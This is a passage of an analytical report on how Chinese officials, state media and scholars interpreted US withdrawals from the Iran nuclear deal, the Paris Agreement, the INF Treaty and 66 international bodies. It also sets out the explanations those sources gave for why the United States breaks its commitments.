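In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the Trump administration tried to use its enforcement clause, known as snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council had endorsed the deal, still named the United States as a participant. According to China Daily, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the United States had given up this right when it quit, and that the exit itself had violated both the deal and the resolution. A further Chinese letter to the Council, *Letter dated 20 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2020), cited 13 Council members that had written in response to the US demand. Britain, France and Germany also held that the United States was no longer a participant. Nearly all Council members, including US allies, therefore shared the view that a state cannot quit an agreement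 and then use its enforcement clause.

The dispute in 2025 was harder for China because the E3 had never left the deal. They triggered snapback on 28 August, citing Iran's "persistent and significant non-performance" (E3, 2025). Fu Cong had already sent the Council a note setting out China's objections in the name of the People's Republic, which gives it more authority than an answer at a press briefing. Fu (2025) argued in *Letter dated 19 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* that the resolution existed to carry out the deal, so its provisions depended on the deal being carried out. He said the United States had prevented that by leaving and restoring sanctions, and that using snapback without first dealing with the US failure would punish Iran alone.

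Fu also argued on procedural grounds that the E3 first had to take their complaint through every stage of the dispute process, and that the joint commission running it could not work properly without the United States. He concluded that any snapback that skipped the commission would be void. His claim about the commission is open to question, since China itself attended a commission meeting in Vienna less than three weeks after the US exit.

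The foreign ministers of China, Iran and Russia then wrote in a joint letter, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, that when the negotiators created snapback, hardly anyone could have expected the United States to be "the first to break its obligations". This comes close to an official Chinese admission that the deal's enforcement procedure guarded against the wrong party. In October the three countries' UN envoys added, in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025), that the E3 "lack the standing" to use snapback because they too had stopped keeping their commitments. China had argued in 2020 that a state outside the deal could not enforce it, and the letter extended this principle to participants that had stayed in but, in Beijing's view, had not met their obligations.

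Few other Council members accepted this. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that only Algeria and Pakistan joined them in voting for it, with nine members against and two abstaining. The E3 and the United States consider the UN sanctions back in force since 28 September 2025. China and Russia maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and that the Council has finished with the matter. Beijing presents this position as a defence of the Council's authority, but it also means China rejects sanctions that Britain and France say every UN member must apply.

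### Force in the middle of negotiations

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan while it was negotiating with Iran. Fu condemned the attack the same weekend in *Remarks on Iran by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN* (2025), noting that the sites were under international safeguards. He also said that the United States had damaged its credibility "both as a country and as a participant in any international negotiations", according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *China says US attack on Iran has damaged Washington’s credibility* (2025). Two days later he complained that the United States had undermined a negotiation it had started.

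This was a more serious charge than the one Chinese officials had made in 2018. If a government leaves agreements, its partners may doubt how long the next one will last, but if it attacks the other side during talks, they may doubt whether talks are safe at all. Fu was speaking about Iran, and although his phrase "any international negotiations" is broad enough to cover AI, applying it that way would be an outsider's inference.

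The United States and Israel again attacked Iran during US–Iranian negotiations on 28 February 2026. The next day Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a Politburo member, told his Russian counterpart that both the strikes during negotiations and the open killing of a sovereign state's leader were unacceptable. China Daily reported his remarks in *US, Israeli strikes on Iran during negotiations 'unacceptable'* (2026).

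In a phone call on 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Wang that the United States had gone to war during negotiations for the second time, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with Iranian Foreign Minister* (2026). Wang urged the United States and Israel to stop fighting and expressed support for Iran's sovereignty, but made no general judgement about American promises. Michigan Public's *Five key takeaways from an annual briefing by China's foreign minister* (2026) reports that on 8 March he said the war "should not have happened". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi on the Iran situation* (2026) reports that he also summed up China's position that day as a call for a ceasefire.

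Beijing had practical reasons to put a ceasefire first. Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil and gas, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that this was putting enormous economic pressure on China. So the harshest official Chinese statement about US credibility in the Iran case comes from an ambassador in a 2025 Council debate, while the higher-ranking Wang concentrated on ending the war.

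### Weak form or US conduct?

*State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (Opinio Juris, 2015) recounts how the State Department confirmed to Congress that the deal was a political commitment. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal with the stroke of a pen. Their warning makes it hard to accept the three foreign ministers' claim that nobody could have foreseen a US breach. One could easily conclude that the deal failed because it was only a political commitment, and that a treaty approved by the Senate would have lasted longer.

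The Chinese sources here tend to describe the deal as a stronger commitment than it was. Huanqiu wrote that the parties had formally signed it and the UN had certified it, although nobody signed it. Summer argued that once the parties sign a deal they must honour it. Fu went furthest and told the UN Security Council that its endorsement had made the deal "legally binding". None of them mentioned the Senate. They objected to US conduct, which they blamed on Trump, the change of administration, or American self-interest.

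Fu had a motive for choosing the strongest legal reading, that the Security Council had made the deal binding, which lawyers dispute. If the deal was binding, the United States broke international law by restoring sanctions, and China has a stronger case that snapback depended on every party keeping its commitments. His note is therefore good evidence of how Beijing argued in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much Chinese officials had trusted the deal's legal force beforehand.

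Taken at face value, though, his argument implies that a binding obligation did not keep the United States in the deal. No Chinese source here says this outright. An outside analyst might add that the deal's legal form still helped China after the exit. In 2020 it gave Beijing a rule to cite against Washington and brought US allies to the same side. It could not restore the sanctions relief or protect Chinese oil buyers.

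The Leveretts found a political weakness in how the deal was made. They argued that Barack Obama had presented it as a narrow technical limit on enrichment when he should have used it to begin a reconciliation with Iran, as Richard Nixon had done with China. In their view, Obama was committing only to waive sanctions while he remained in office. The deal then had few defenders in Washington once Trump wanted to satisfy his voters and had replaced the advisers who favoured staying in. Chinese readers could find this explanation in the journal in 2018, but it came from Americans, and Fu's later statements did not blame Obama.

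### What Beijing still asks Washington to promise

On 17 June 2026, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding, according to the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. They agreed to end the fighting, reopen the strait, and hold 60 days of negotiations on a nuclear agreement. China supported the memorandum, according to the headline of China Daily's *China backs US-Iran deal* (2026). At the Council in July, China's representative welcomed the plan to have the Council endorse the final agreement, although the United States had left the 2015 deal despite the same endorsement.

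By then the ceasefire was already in trouble. France and the United States blamed Iranian attacks on ships and neighbouring states, while China spoke of "setbacks" without saying who had caused them. On 10 September Sun Lei, China's deputy UN ambassador, named the US exit from the 2015 deal, its use of force during negotiations and its sanctions as the main causes of the crisis. Xinhua's *China calls for political settlement of Iranian nuclear issue* (2026) reports that he called on the United States to commit clearly to not using force again and to ensure that any future agreement was carried out.

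Sun had just criticised the US government for its treatment of an earlier promise when he asked it for a new one. The demand could mean that Chinese officials believe a public US commitment would still have some effect, or that they want Washington on record so that a later breach would harm it more. Sun did not propose a penalty for a second US exit or any other way to make the promise harder to break.

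Two weeks later Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington. Both governments' statements said that Iran should honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The AP reported no similar statement about the US exit or the strikes. The two sides also extended a trade truce by two months and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so China's complaints about Iran did not stop it from making new arrangements with the same president.

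Geng Shuang, by then a diplomat at China's UN mission, had taken the same line on Iran's commitment a year earlier, according to China Daily (2025), so it was not a concession to Trump. But Geng had also demanded that other countries respect Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Sun had combined the line with demands on Washington. On 27 October 2026, a month after the summit, Fu Cong again addressed both sides at the Security Council, telling Iran to keep its commitment and urging the United States to pledge not to attack it again, according to China Daily's *China calls for balanced approach to Iran nuclear issue* (2026).

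## Chinese readings of the US exits from the Paris Agreement and 66 international bodies

China had a large stake in the Paris Agreement. In 2016 Beijing called climate cooperation "a pillar of the China-U.S. bilateral relationship". Yet the Chinese foreign ministry reacted mildly to both US exits. It criticised Washington most sharply when the United States rejoined between the two exits.

### The first exit

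After Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017, authoritative Chinese sources uniformly avoided criticising the decision directly, according to Swaine's survey. They repeated a few set sentences, saying that climate change was a challenge from which "no country can stand aloof" and that China would carry out the agreement "however the other countries may change". Swaine found at most one statement that even implied that Washington was being irresponsible. The exit hardly changed the official wording, since the ministry had already used nearly the same sentences in March.

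Swaine's explanation was that Xi Jinping was cultivating good relations with Trump and that Beijing hoped Trump or a successor would reverse course. Later events fit this explanation, since by August 2019, during a trade war, Fu Cong was listing the Paris Agreement among several obligations the United States had abandoned.

Commentators went further than officials, though Swaine found them more disappointed than angry. The *Global Times* argued that Trump cared only about what mattered to his domestic supporters, so China should not expect to persuade him. Liu Qiang, an energy economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), thought the exit would be mostly symbolic, but warned that it could weaken China's motivation to build a carbon market. Chai Qimin of a government climate research centre said that many Chinese clean-energy firms had already lost value and found it harder to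 borrow. None of Swaine's sources claimed that the exit would benefit China, and several denied that China could replace the US as a global leader.

Chinese academics were already writing about US credibility in 2017. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2017), in *The withdrawal of the U.S. from the Paris Agreement*, listed damage to US political credibility among the consequences of leaving. In the same journal, Zhang Haibin of Peking University and colleagues (2017) called the exit a bad precedent that would weaken countries' confidence in climate cooperation. If the world keeps to a fixed total of emissions, other countries must cut whatever the United States does not. They estimated that, on a path to limiting warming to 2°C, this would shrink China's economy in 2030 by an extra $22 billion to $71 billion, depending on how far the United States fell short. But the Paris Agreement does not oblige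 China to make up an American shortfall, so Beijing would bear most of this cost only if it chose to compensate.

The Peking University team advised China to aim for the upper end of its existing targets, to replace joint US–Chinese leadership with a group of five, and to keep the United States engaged. This is a form of hedging in which China would continue to cooperate with Washington but depend on it less.

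### The return

The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement under Joe Biden in February 2021, and in April Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, travelled to Shanghai. Han Zheng, then a vice-premier, told Kerry that China welcomed the return and expected the United States to "uphold the agreement", the South China Morning Post reported.

The foreign ministry was less polite. On 16 April 2021 its spokesperson Zhao Lijian said that the United States had chosen "to come and go as it likes", and that its return was "by no means a glorious comeback" but a truant going back to class. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 16, 2021* also records his complaints that the United States had not submitted a new national target, explained how it would make up for four lost years, or paid its overdue contribution to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects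 in developing countries. Barack Obama had pledged to cut US emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and by the end of 2019 they were 12% below it.

Zhao was replying to an unnamed State Department official who had said that China was not doing enough to meet the agreement's goals, so his complaint about US reliability also served to deflect a demand on China. It was still fair, because rejoining had restored US membership but not the emissions cuts or the money.

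Wu Changhua (2021), who headed a Chinese environmental association, argued in *'Blackmailing' China on climate action won't work (Part II)* that returning to an agreement does not restore confidence. Wu wrote that the damage "cannot be repaired easily" even after Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, and that America's increasingly divided politics added "more uncertainty and unpredictability". The state broadcaster published the article on its English website during Kerry's visit, when Beijing had reason to lower American expectations.

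The two governments worked together despite this distrust. On the day of Zhao's remarks, Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, were finishing two days of talks that produced the *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021). It was a political commitment by both countries to cooperate with each other and within the Paris Agreement. China risked little by making it, since its own climate plans did not depend on the US keeping its commitments.

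### The second exit

After Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs returned to its language of 2017. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 21, 2025*, Guo said that China was "concerned", that no country could stay insulated from climate change, and that China's own efforts would not change. He also spoke of a "new starting point" in relations with the new administration. At the same briefing, he said that US conduct "makes people question the credibility of the US as a country", but he was talking about Cuba, which the US had taken off its list of state sponsors of terrorism and put back six days later. Evidently, the ministry could use a policy reversal to question US credibility but chose not to do so over Paris.

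State media were blunter. A China Daily editorial, *Climate pact withdrawal breaks trust in US* (2025), argued that the exit cast doubt on many other US commitments, such as climate aid to poorer countries. CGTN, the state broadcaster, described a "decade-long policy oscillation" in *Implications of the U.S.'s climate policy reversal* (2025). In an article for Huanqiu, Wei Han of Beijing Foreign Studies University traced the swings from Obama to Trump to Biden and back to Trump, and concluded that leaving again had weakened the trust underlying climate cooperation.

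After the US announced its first exit from the Paris Agreement in 2017, foreign governments could hope that the next president would rejoin and that the US would then stay. Biden did rejoin, but the return lasted four years. Other governments now have to treat any US return as temporary, and the emissions targets that come with it as provisional. Obama's target was for 2025 and Biden's first was for 2030, so each president was certain to leave office before his target fell due.

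Formal membership is also a poor guide to what the United States is doing. The country was outside the Paris Agreement for only 107 days between its first exit and its return. But Trump had said in June 2017, more than three years before the exit took effect, that it would immediately stop carrying out its commitments. The long notice period did little to keep the United States cutting emissions.

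Trump ordered both US exits from the Paris Agreement, so the exits alone cannot show whether Republican presidents in general tend to withdraw or only Trump does. Chinese explanations based on the two parties alternating in power need other evidence.

Liu Zhenmin, China's special envoy for climate change, has criticized the second US exit but drawn a more hopeful lesson from it. In March 2025 he said it had created the "most challenging moment" since climate negotiations began in 1990 (Bloomberg Law, *China’s Envoy Sees Climate Fight Advancing Even Without US*, 2025). At COP30, the UN climate conference that November, he called the US absence "terrible" and "a very bad example" (Weise, *China’s top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump’s ‘bad example’*, 2025). But in NewsChina's *Partners in Action (II)*, he called the withdrawal "likely temporary" and predicted that the United States would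 eventually come back. In the meantime, he said, China could work with American universities and with states such as California.

In the same interview, Liu said that the agreement's system of letting each country set its own targets "fits well into the US's political and legal systems". Liu was unusual among Chinese officials in considering what kind of agreement the United States can accept, but did not discuss the drawback that a president can drop a target that a predecessor set without Congress.

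Others were less sure that the US would reverse its second exit from the Paris Agreement as it had the first. *US retreat from Paris Agreement comes at a steep cost*, a commentary posted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, pointed out that the first absence was short enough for a quick reset, including renewed climate diplomacy with Beijing. The second exit came with a commitment to expand oil production and dismantle climate policies, which a later president would find harder to undo.

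These writers mostly explain the problem without drawing lessons or proposing remedies. Wu came closest to saying that partners should expect further US reversals, and the Peking University team proposed a remedy in 2017, before the second exit. None of them called for a penalty on leaving or a longer notice period.

### Leaving 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on withdrawing the US from 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN entities. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded at the next day's press briefing that "it is no longer news that the United States withdraws from international organizations". According to CCTV+'s *China affirms support for UN following US withdrawal from 66 int'l organizations* (2026), Mao also warned against a world in which "might makes right" and promised that China would always support the UN. Guo had expressed concern a year earlier,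 but Mao treated withdrawal as normal American behaviour and used it to present China as the dependable power.

The US withdrawal from 66 bodies is more limited than it appears. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026) reports a calculation by Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that these bodies accounted for less than 3% of US contributions to international organisations in 2023. IDDRI, a French policy institute, put the share for all withdrawals announced between January 2025 and January 2026 at about 4%. It noted that the United States was staying where its economic interests were at stake, as in the World Trade Organization and the International Maritime Organization. The United States is also remaining in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

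A few of the bodies do important work, including the UN's trade and development body, its regional economic commissions, UN Women and the UN Population Fund. The most important is the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), under which all the climate negotiations take place. The sums involved are small for Washington, but IDDRI estimates that the UNFCCC and the UN's climate science panel could lose about 22% of their budgets.

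The UNFCCC exit also differs legally from the Paris exits, because the Senate approved the convention. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the only member to announce that it is leaving. An outside analyst could group the convention with the INF Treaty as Senate-approved agreements that Trump left, but the Chinese officials and scholars cited here did not mention the Senate.

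Zhu Jiejin, a UN specialist at Fudan University, said in *Exit of US from key intl groups draws criticism* (Yang and Mo, 2026) that the United States had generally followed withdrawal procedures in Trump's first term. Now, Zhu said, it was simply ceasing to take part and pay, even where treaties required continued support. According to Just Security, the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing participation or funding, which partly supports Zhu's account. However, the United States did follow the UNFCCC's notice procedure. Zhu summed up Trump's approach as "use it if it fits, quit if it doesn't" and said it was damaging American credibility, which Zhu considered the core of leadership.

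Liu Zhenmin again advised calm. In *International climate endeavors shouldn't stall* (Liu, 2026), the envoy called the exits a "selective withdrawal" by one of 193 UN members and hoped that the United States would return. Liu named preventing a world war, addressing climate change, and effectively regulating artificial intelligence as three tasks for all countries, and said developing countries should work on them instead of losing confidence because of the US decision. Liu mentioned both the exits and AI, but did not say what the exits meant for an AI agreement with Washington.

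### What China did about its own commitments

China did not weaken its climate targets in response to either US exit from the Paris Agreement. After the 2017 announcement, it stood by a pledge of $3.1 billion in climate aid to other developing countries, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. In the autumn of 2020, shortly before the first US exit took effect, China strengthened its targets, promising to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060.

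China has followed a similar but more cautious pattern since Trump's re-election. In November 2024 Liu Zhenmin said that China would move from limiting emissions per unit of economic output to capping total emissions by 2030, as S&P Global's *China’s carbon policy aims for caps on total emissions by 2030* (2024) reported. In September 2025 Xi announced a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. Liu called China's efforts "very ambitious", while the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called them "clearly disappointing". The target went further than China's earlier promises, but it was a small step for the world's largest emitter.

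China had its own reasons to keep its climate commitments. According to *Braced for impact* (Liu Yuanling, 2026), Chinese factories make over 80% of the world's solar modules and 70% of its wind power equipment, so China earns money from the energy transition whether or not the United States takes part. But a country that limits its missiles while its rival does not may become less safe, and the same could be true of some limits on AI. China's steadiness on climate is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the United States left an agreement on such limits.

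Some Chinese scholars saw the US withdrawal as an opportunity for China. Wang Can of Tsinghua University told CGTN (2026) that the second US exit from the Paris Agreement gave China room to strengthen its role in climate governance and work more closely with the EU. Liu Yuanling, a CASS researcher, was more cautious and wrote that China did not aim to replace any country.

So far the government has acted more as Liu Yuanling describes. It has decided not to host the 2028 climate conference, according to *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Hosting would have brought pressure for deeper emissions cuts, which groups tied to the coal industry oppose, and a bigger role could have brought demands for more climate aid. A person familiar with official thinking told Reuters that Beijing believed it was already leading in renewable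 technology. In AI, by contrast, China has promoted a new international organisation of its own.

In June 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said the climate process would not "even slow down" just because individual countries were absent. AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) noted that no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Five months later COP31, in Turkey, ended without an overarching agreement. The EU and Pacific island states rejected the final text because it did not mention fossil fuels directly, and many poorer countries objected that it lacked clear promises of money. The lack of clear funding promises is consistent with Liu Zhenmin's warning that rich countries had lost their leader, but China had itself resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels. Li Gao, who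 led China's delegation, said China was deeply disappointed and would still carry out its national climate plan, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

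## Why Chinese scholars think the United States breaks commitments

Chinese officials mostly condemn US exits without explaining them. Scholars have offered four main explanations: that Washington simply follows its interests, that its two parties undo each other's work, that Donald Trump is unusual, and that the United States is reacting to the loss of its lead over other powers. Waiting for the next president is an option for a partner who blames Trump, but not for one who blames the balance of power.

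### Guo Xiaobing on the INF Treaty

Guo Xiaobing directed the arms control centre at the state think tank CICIR. In *A Brief Analysis of the Motives and Impact of the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), Guo thought three existing explanations for the withdrawal were each partly right. Some analysts thought Washington had long wanted to build the missiles the treaty banned and was using Russian violations as an excuse. Others blamed the Republican Party's approach to arms control, or John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser. Guo combined these explanations using a scheme from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, which sorts causes into the international system, domestic politics and the individual leader.

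At the international level, Guo argued that the United States had become anxious about losing its lead. George W. Bush's administration had discussed leaving the INF Treaty or opening it to other countries, but felt secure in its military superiority and never made this a priority. After the 2008 financial crisis, China's economy gained on America's, Russia modernised its forces, and US strategy turned from terrorism to competition with both countries. Guo doubted it was a coincidence that Russian violations became an issue at the same time. He pointed out that in 2013, before Washington formally accused Russia, the US military was already considering which weapons to build if the treaty ended. But he also reported that two leading Republicans in Congress had written to Barack Obama in October 2012 about serious Russian violations, so the military may have been planning for the end of a treaty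 it thought Russia was breaking.

Guo's domestic explanation begins with the Republican principle of "peace through strength". He wrote that Republicans believe the United States can outspend any rival in an arms race and should negotiate from that position. More than 40 Republican members of the House signed a letter supporting the exit, while three senior Democratic senators wrote to Trump opposing it. Guo also thought public pressure had faded. Nearly a million people had demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, but Trump's announcement brought no large protests.

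Guo called Trump's character and advisers the key factor in the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. In December 2017 the State Department called the treaty a pillar of international security, and until October 2018 US policy was to stay in it and press Russia to comply. Between those dates, the more cautious Rex Tillerson and H. R. McMaster left the administration and Bolton joined it. Guo noted that a president can leave a treaty without the approval of Congress, so one person's temperament has great influence. The American writer Max Boot had praised the INF withdrawal as sound policy, unlike Trump's other withdrawals. Guo replied that Trump himself saw little difference between one *tuiqun* (withdrawal from a group) and another.

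One exit is not enough to establish which of these causes was necessary, but Guo's comparison with Bush narrows them down. Bush was also a Republican who employed Bolton, and he left the ABM Treaty but stayed in the INF Treaty. Party and adviser were therefore not enough on their own to make the United States leave the INF Treaty. The remaining causes are Trump's character and the shift in power, which are hard to separate because Trump took office while the shift was under way.

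Guo attributed what had happened to the president's freedom to act alone, but did not suggest that a future partner should try to limit that freedom.

### Treaties that serve American interests

Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University argued in *Liberation Army Daily* that the US exit from the INF Treaty was "entirely logical" because the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests (Hiim and Trøan, 2021, *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*). Wu Chunsi more specifically linked US exits from arms control treaties to a pursuit of "absolute strategic and technological superiority" (Wu, 2020, *Changes in International Arms Control and China's Role*).

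The same explanation is common in state media. In January 2026 Huanqiu quoted the view that Washington quits any international body that does not let it dominate or that restrains its unilateral actions. In *America's fickle commitments*, a commentary for the broadcaster CGTN, Yu Ruo (2025) wrote that the United States embraces international rules "when expedient" and discards them otherwise.

Self-interest is hard to disprove as an explanation because it fits a decision to stay in an agreement as well as a decision to leave. It also fits China, which stayed out of the INF Treaty to keep its own missiles. It does not explain why the United States reverses its decisions so often. Yu's main example was UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, which the United States decided in July 2025 to leave for the third time, two years after rejoining. American interests in UNESCO are unlikely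 to have reversed that quickly, but a different president had taken office and judged them differently.

*Does the US Still Have Credibility?* (Fan Gaoyue, 2018) argues that Trump's complaint that the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal and the Trans-Pacific Partnership were unfair to the United States was an excuse for escaping obligations. Fan, a former specialist at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, asked how the agreements could be unfair to the United States when it had played a leading part in designing them. But Obama's government had finished negotiating all three, and Trump had campaigned against them, so Trump may well have believed that they were bad bargains.

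### Distrust that came before the exits

Hiim and Trøan's *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century* (*Journal of Contemporary China*, 2021) examines how Chinese strategists and experts judged nuclear arms control over the previous decade. The two Norwegian researchers compared assessments from the Obama years with those made under Trump. Their material includes the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, and the work of civilian scholars such as Ling.

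Chinese observers were deeply suspicious of arms control even when its prospects looked good. They dismissed Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons as "hollow talk", and a 2013 Chinese military text described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Strategists accepted that US–Russian agreements could benefit China by lowering the risk of nuclear war, but worried that success would bring pressure on China to join. They also feared that greater openness about China's small arsenal would make the arsenal easier to destroy.

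Chinese attitudes hardened under Donald Trump. Many analysts thought the US call for three-way talks with Russia and China was an attempt to blame China if New START collapsed. They took the 2019 US review of missile defence as another sign that Washington wanted "absolute security", the ability to attack without fear of retaliation. Joe Biden's election did little to change this. Chinese observers welcomed the extension of New START but expected Biden to use arms control to claim "moral supremacy" while still seeking military superiority.

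Hiim and Trøan consider this view too cynical but not baseless, since US officials had made few specific proposals that would benefit China. They attribute the view to "many" Chinese analysts but don't say how many disagreed. Still, the distrust was already strong under Obama, before any of the three exits covered here. Much of it concerned what the United States wanted from an agreement, and a US promise to stay in a treaty will not make it more attractive to an analyst who thinks the treaty is a trap.

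The accusation appeared later in official texts. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compared China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found that only the last directly blames the United States and refers repeatedly to unilateral withdrawals. The United States had left the ABM Treaty three years before the 2005 paper, so this one withdrawal was not enough for China to include the accusation in its white papers.

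### Jiang He on lawful but illegitimate exits

Jiang He, a law professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, focused more on why international law fails to stop such exits than on American motives. In *The Treaty Withdrawal Mechanism*, Jiang (2020) called an exit lawful if it follows the existing rules, and legitimate if it also has a moral basis. Jiang judged that basis mainly by whether the exit endangers international peace and security.

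Jiang judged the US exit from the INF Treaty lawful by these standards, because he accepted that each state decides for itself when its supreme interests are at risk. But he considered it illegitimate because it revived the danger of a nuclear arms race and might encourage more countries to build nuclear weapons. He reached the same verdict on France's exit from the UN Industrial Development Organization, which helps poorer countries industrialise. France followed the rules and left to save on membership fees, but in Jiang's view it weakened an effort to reduce the inequality that feeds conflict.

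Jiang put much of the blame on vague law. Under Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The drafting conference added the second exception at the last moment, by 26 votes to 25 with 37 abstentions, and lawyers still disagree about which treaties it covers. However, this vagueness did not affect the three US cases, because Article 56 does not apply to treaties with exit clauses or to political commitments.

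Jiang also blamed the populism that followed the 2008 financial crisis, great powers that treat their sovereignty as absolute, and the individualism of the common-law tradition that Britain and the United States share. The common-law explanation does not fit France, whose legal system is not based on common law. Exits in general do not seem to have become more common, judging by Jiang's figures. He cited 710 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1970 and 1994, and 624 treaty terminations and withdrawals between 1995 and 2019. The later total was also smaller relative to the number of ratifications.

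As a remedy, Jiang proposed judging exits by the values in Xi Jinping's phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", and relying more on soft law, meaning written understandings that are not legally binding. His model was the memoranda and cooperation plans of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. He wrote that the countries involved observe these documents in practice and that some may develop into binding rules.

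Jiang did not propose a penalty for leaving a treaty, a longer notice period or a narrower exit clause, and he named no body to decide whether an exit is legitimate. Soft law is also easier to abandon than a treaty. It may work between China and a country that wants Chinese investment, but that is little evidence that it would keep a rival as powerful as the United States to its commitments. Jiang expected treaty exits to remain normal for some time.

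### Two parties, one president or a lasting change?

Guo referred readers to Fan Jishe's 2014 book *Party Politics in US Arms Control Policy* for the role of political parties. Fan is now deputy head of the international strategy institute at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. In *The Mechanism and Evolution of US Ideological Diplomacy*, Fan (2023) argued that Trump's attitude to international institutions had helped to fundamentally challenge the ideological tradition of US foreign policy. He described that tradition under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, so the article treats Trump as a break with both parties' earlier practice.

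The UNESCO case also shows that a change of party does not explain every reversal. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, first took the United States out in 1984, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, brought it back in 2003.

In *From Institutional War to Economic Competition*, a study of US policy towards China from 2009 to 2018, Wang Hao of Fudan University argued that a shift in the balance of power made the two countries rivals, while American domestic politics determined what they competed over and how. Obama tried to constrain China through rules and multilateral institutions. Trump preferred direct economic pressure, which Wang attributed to changes in the domestic forces behind US policy. If Wang is right, a new president may well change how the United States uses agreements, but the rivalry will continue.

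Jie Dalei of Peking University argued in *The 2024 US Election and American Foreign Strategy in the "Post-Post-Cold War Era"* (2024) that US administrations since 2017 have followed a similar overall strategy, with only secondary differences. Under both Trump and Biden, Jie wrote, the United States intervened less abroad, lost interest in spreading democracy and protected its industries more. This argument is persuasive about trade but less so about treaties. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, which Trump had left, and extended New START, so the change of president mattered to the other parties to both agreements.

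Zhao Minghao and Qiu Jiachang (2025), also at Fudan, emphasised Trump himself. *Responding to a Competitive Multipolar World* described the foreign policy of his second term as highly personal, top-down and drawn to "big deals". A president who works this way can make or drop an agreement quickly. But Zhao and Qiu also wrote that right-wing populism is becoming mainstream in the United States, which suggests that the pattern may not end when Trump leaves office.

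Two researchers at CICIR have recently pointed to longer-term causes. Li Yan (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Foreign Policy Preferences*, wrote that a crisis of government at home and a loss of credibility abroad were making US policy less coherent. Wang Lei (2026), in *Trump's Strategic Retrenchment Here to Stay*, argued that the shift in US strategy is "not temporary" and has both domestic and international causes. In 2019 their colleague Guo had treated Trump's character as the key factor. Trump's re-election may have changed minds at CICIR, though Guo was explaining US policy on a single treaty, while Wang Lei was explaining US foreign policy as a whole.

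### Yan Xuetong on credibility and leadership

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University writes about what a country loses by breaking its word. In *Strategic Challenges for China's Rise* (Yan, 2017), he applied his theory of "moral realism" to a rising power that must compete with a dominant one. He argues that such a power needs other countries to trust it. In his book *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, he writes that moral actions help a rising power "to establish a degree of credibility" (quoted in New York Journal of Books, *Xuetong Yan*).

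The idea comes partly from the *Xunzi*, a Chinese work on statecraft more than two thousand years old. As alicemaz's essay *china's rise and xunist realism* explains it, no state can rule the world by force alone, so a leading state needs followers. Its "strategic credibility" depends on its power, its values and whether others can trust it. *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, a briefing from the Finnish research institute FIIA, says Yan believes a state needs a moral foreign policy to be recognised as a leader, but also needs a strong economy and military.

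The theory predicts that Washington will lose followers because of its exits, and that China can gain them by keeping its own promises. China kept its climate policy steady after both US exits from the Paris Agreement, which fits the theory, although it also had economic reasons to do so. Under the theory, Beijing also has a motive to publicise every US exit, whether or not the exit harmed China. Complaints about American credibility may therefore be part of a contest for leadership, and they do not prove that Chinese officials are afraid to sign an agreement with Washington.

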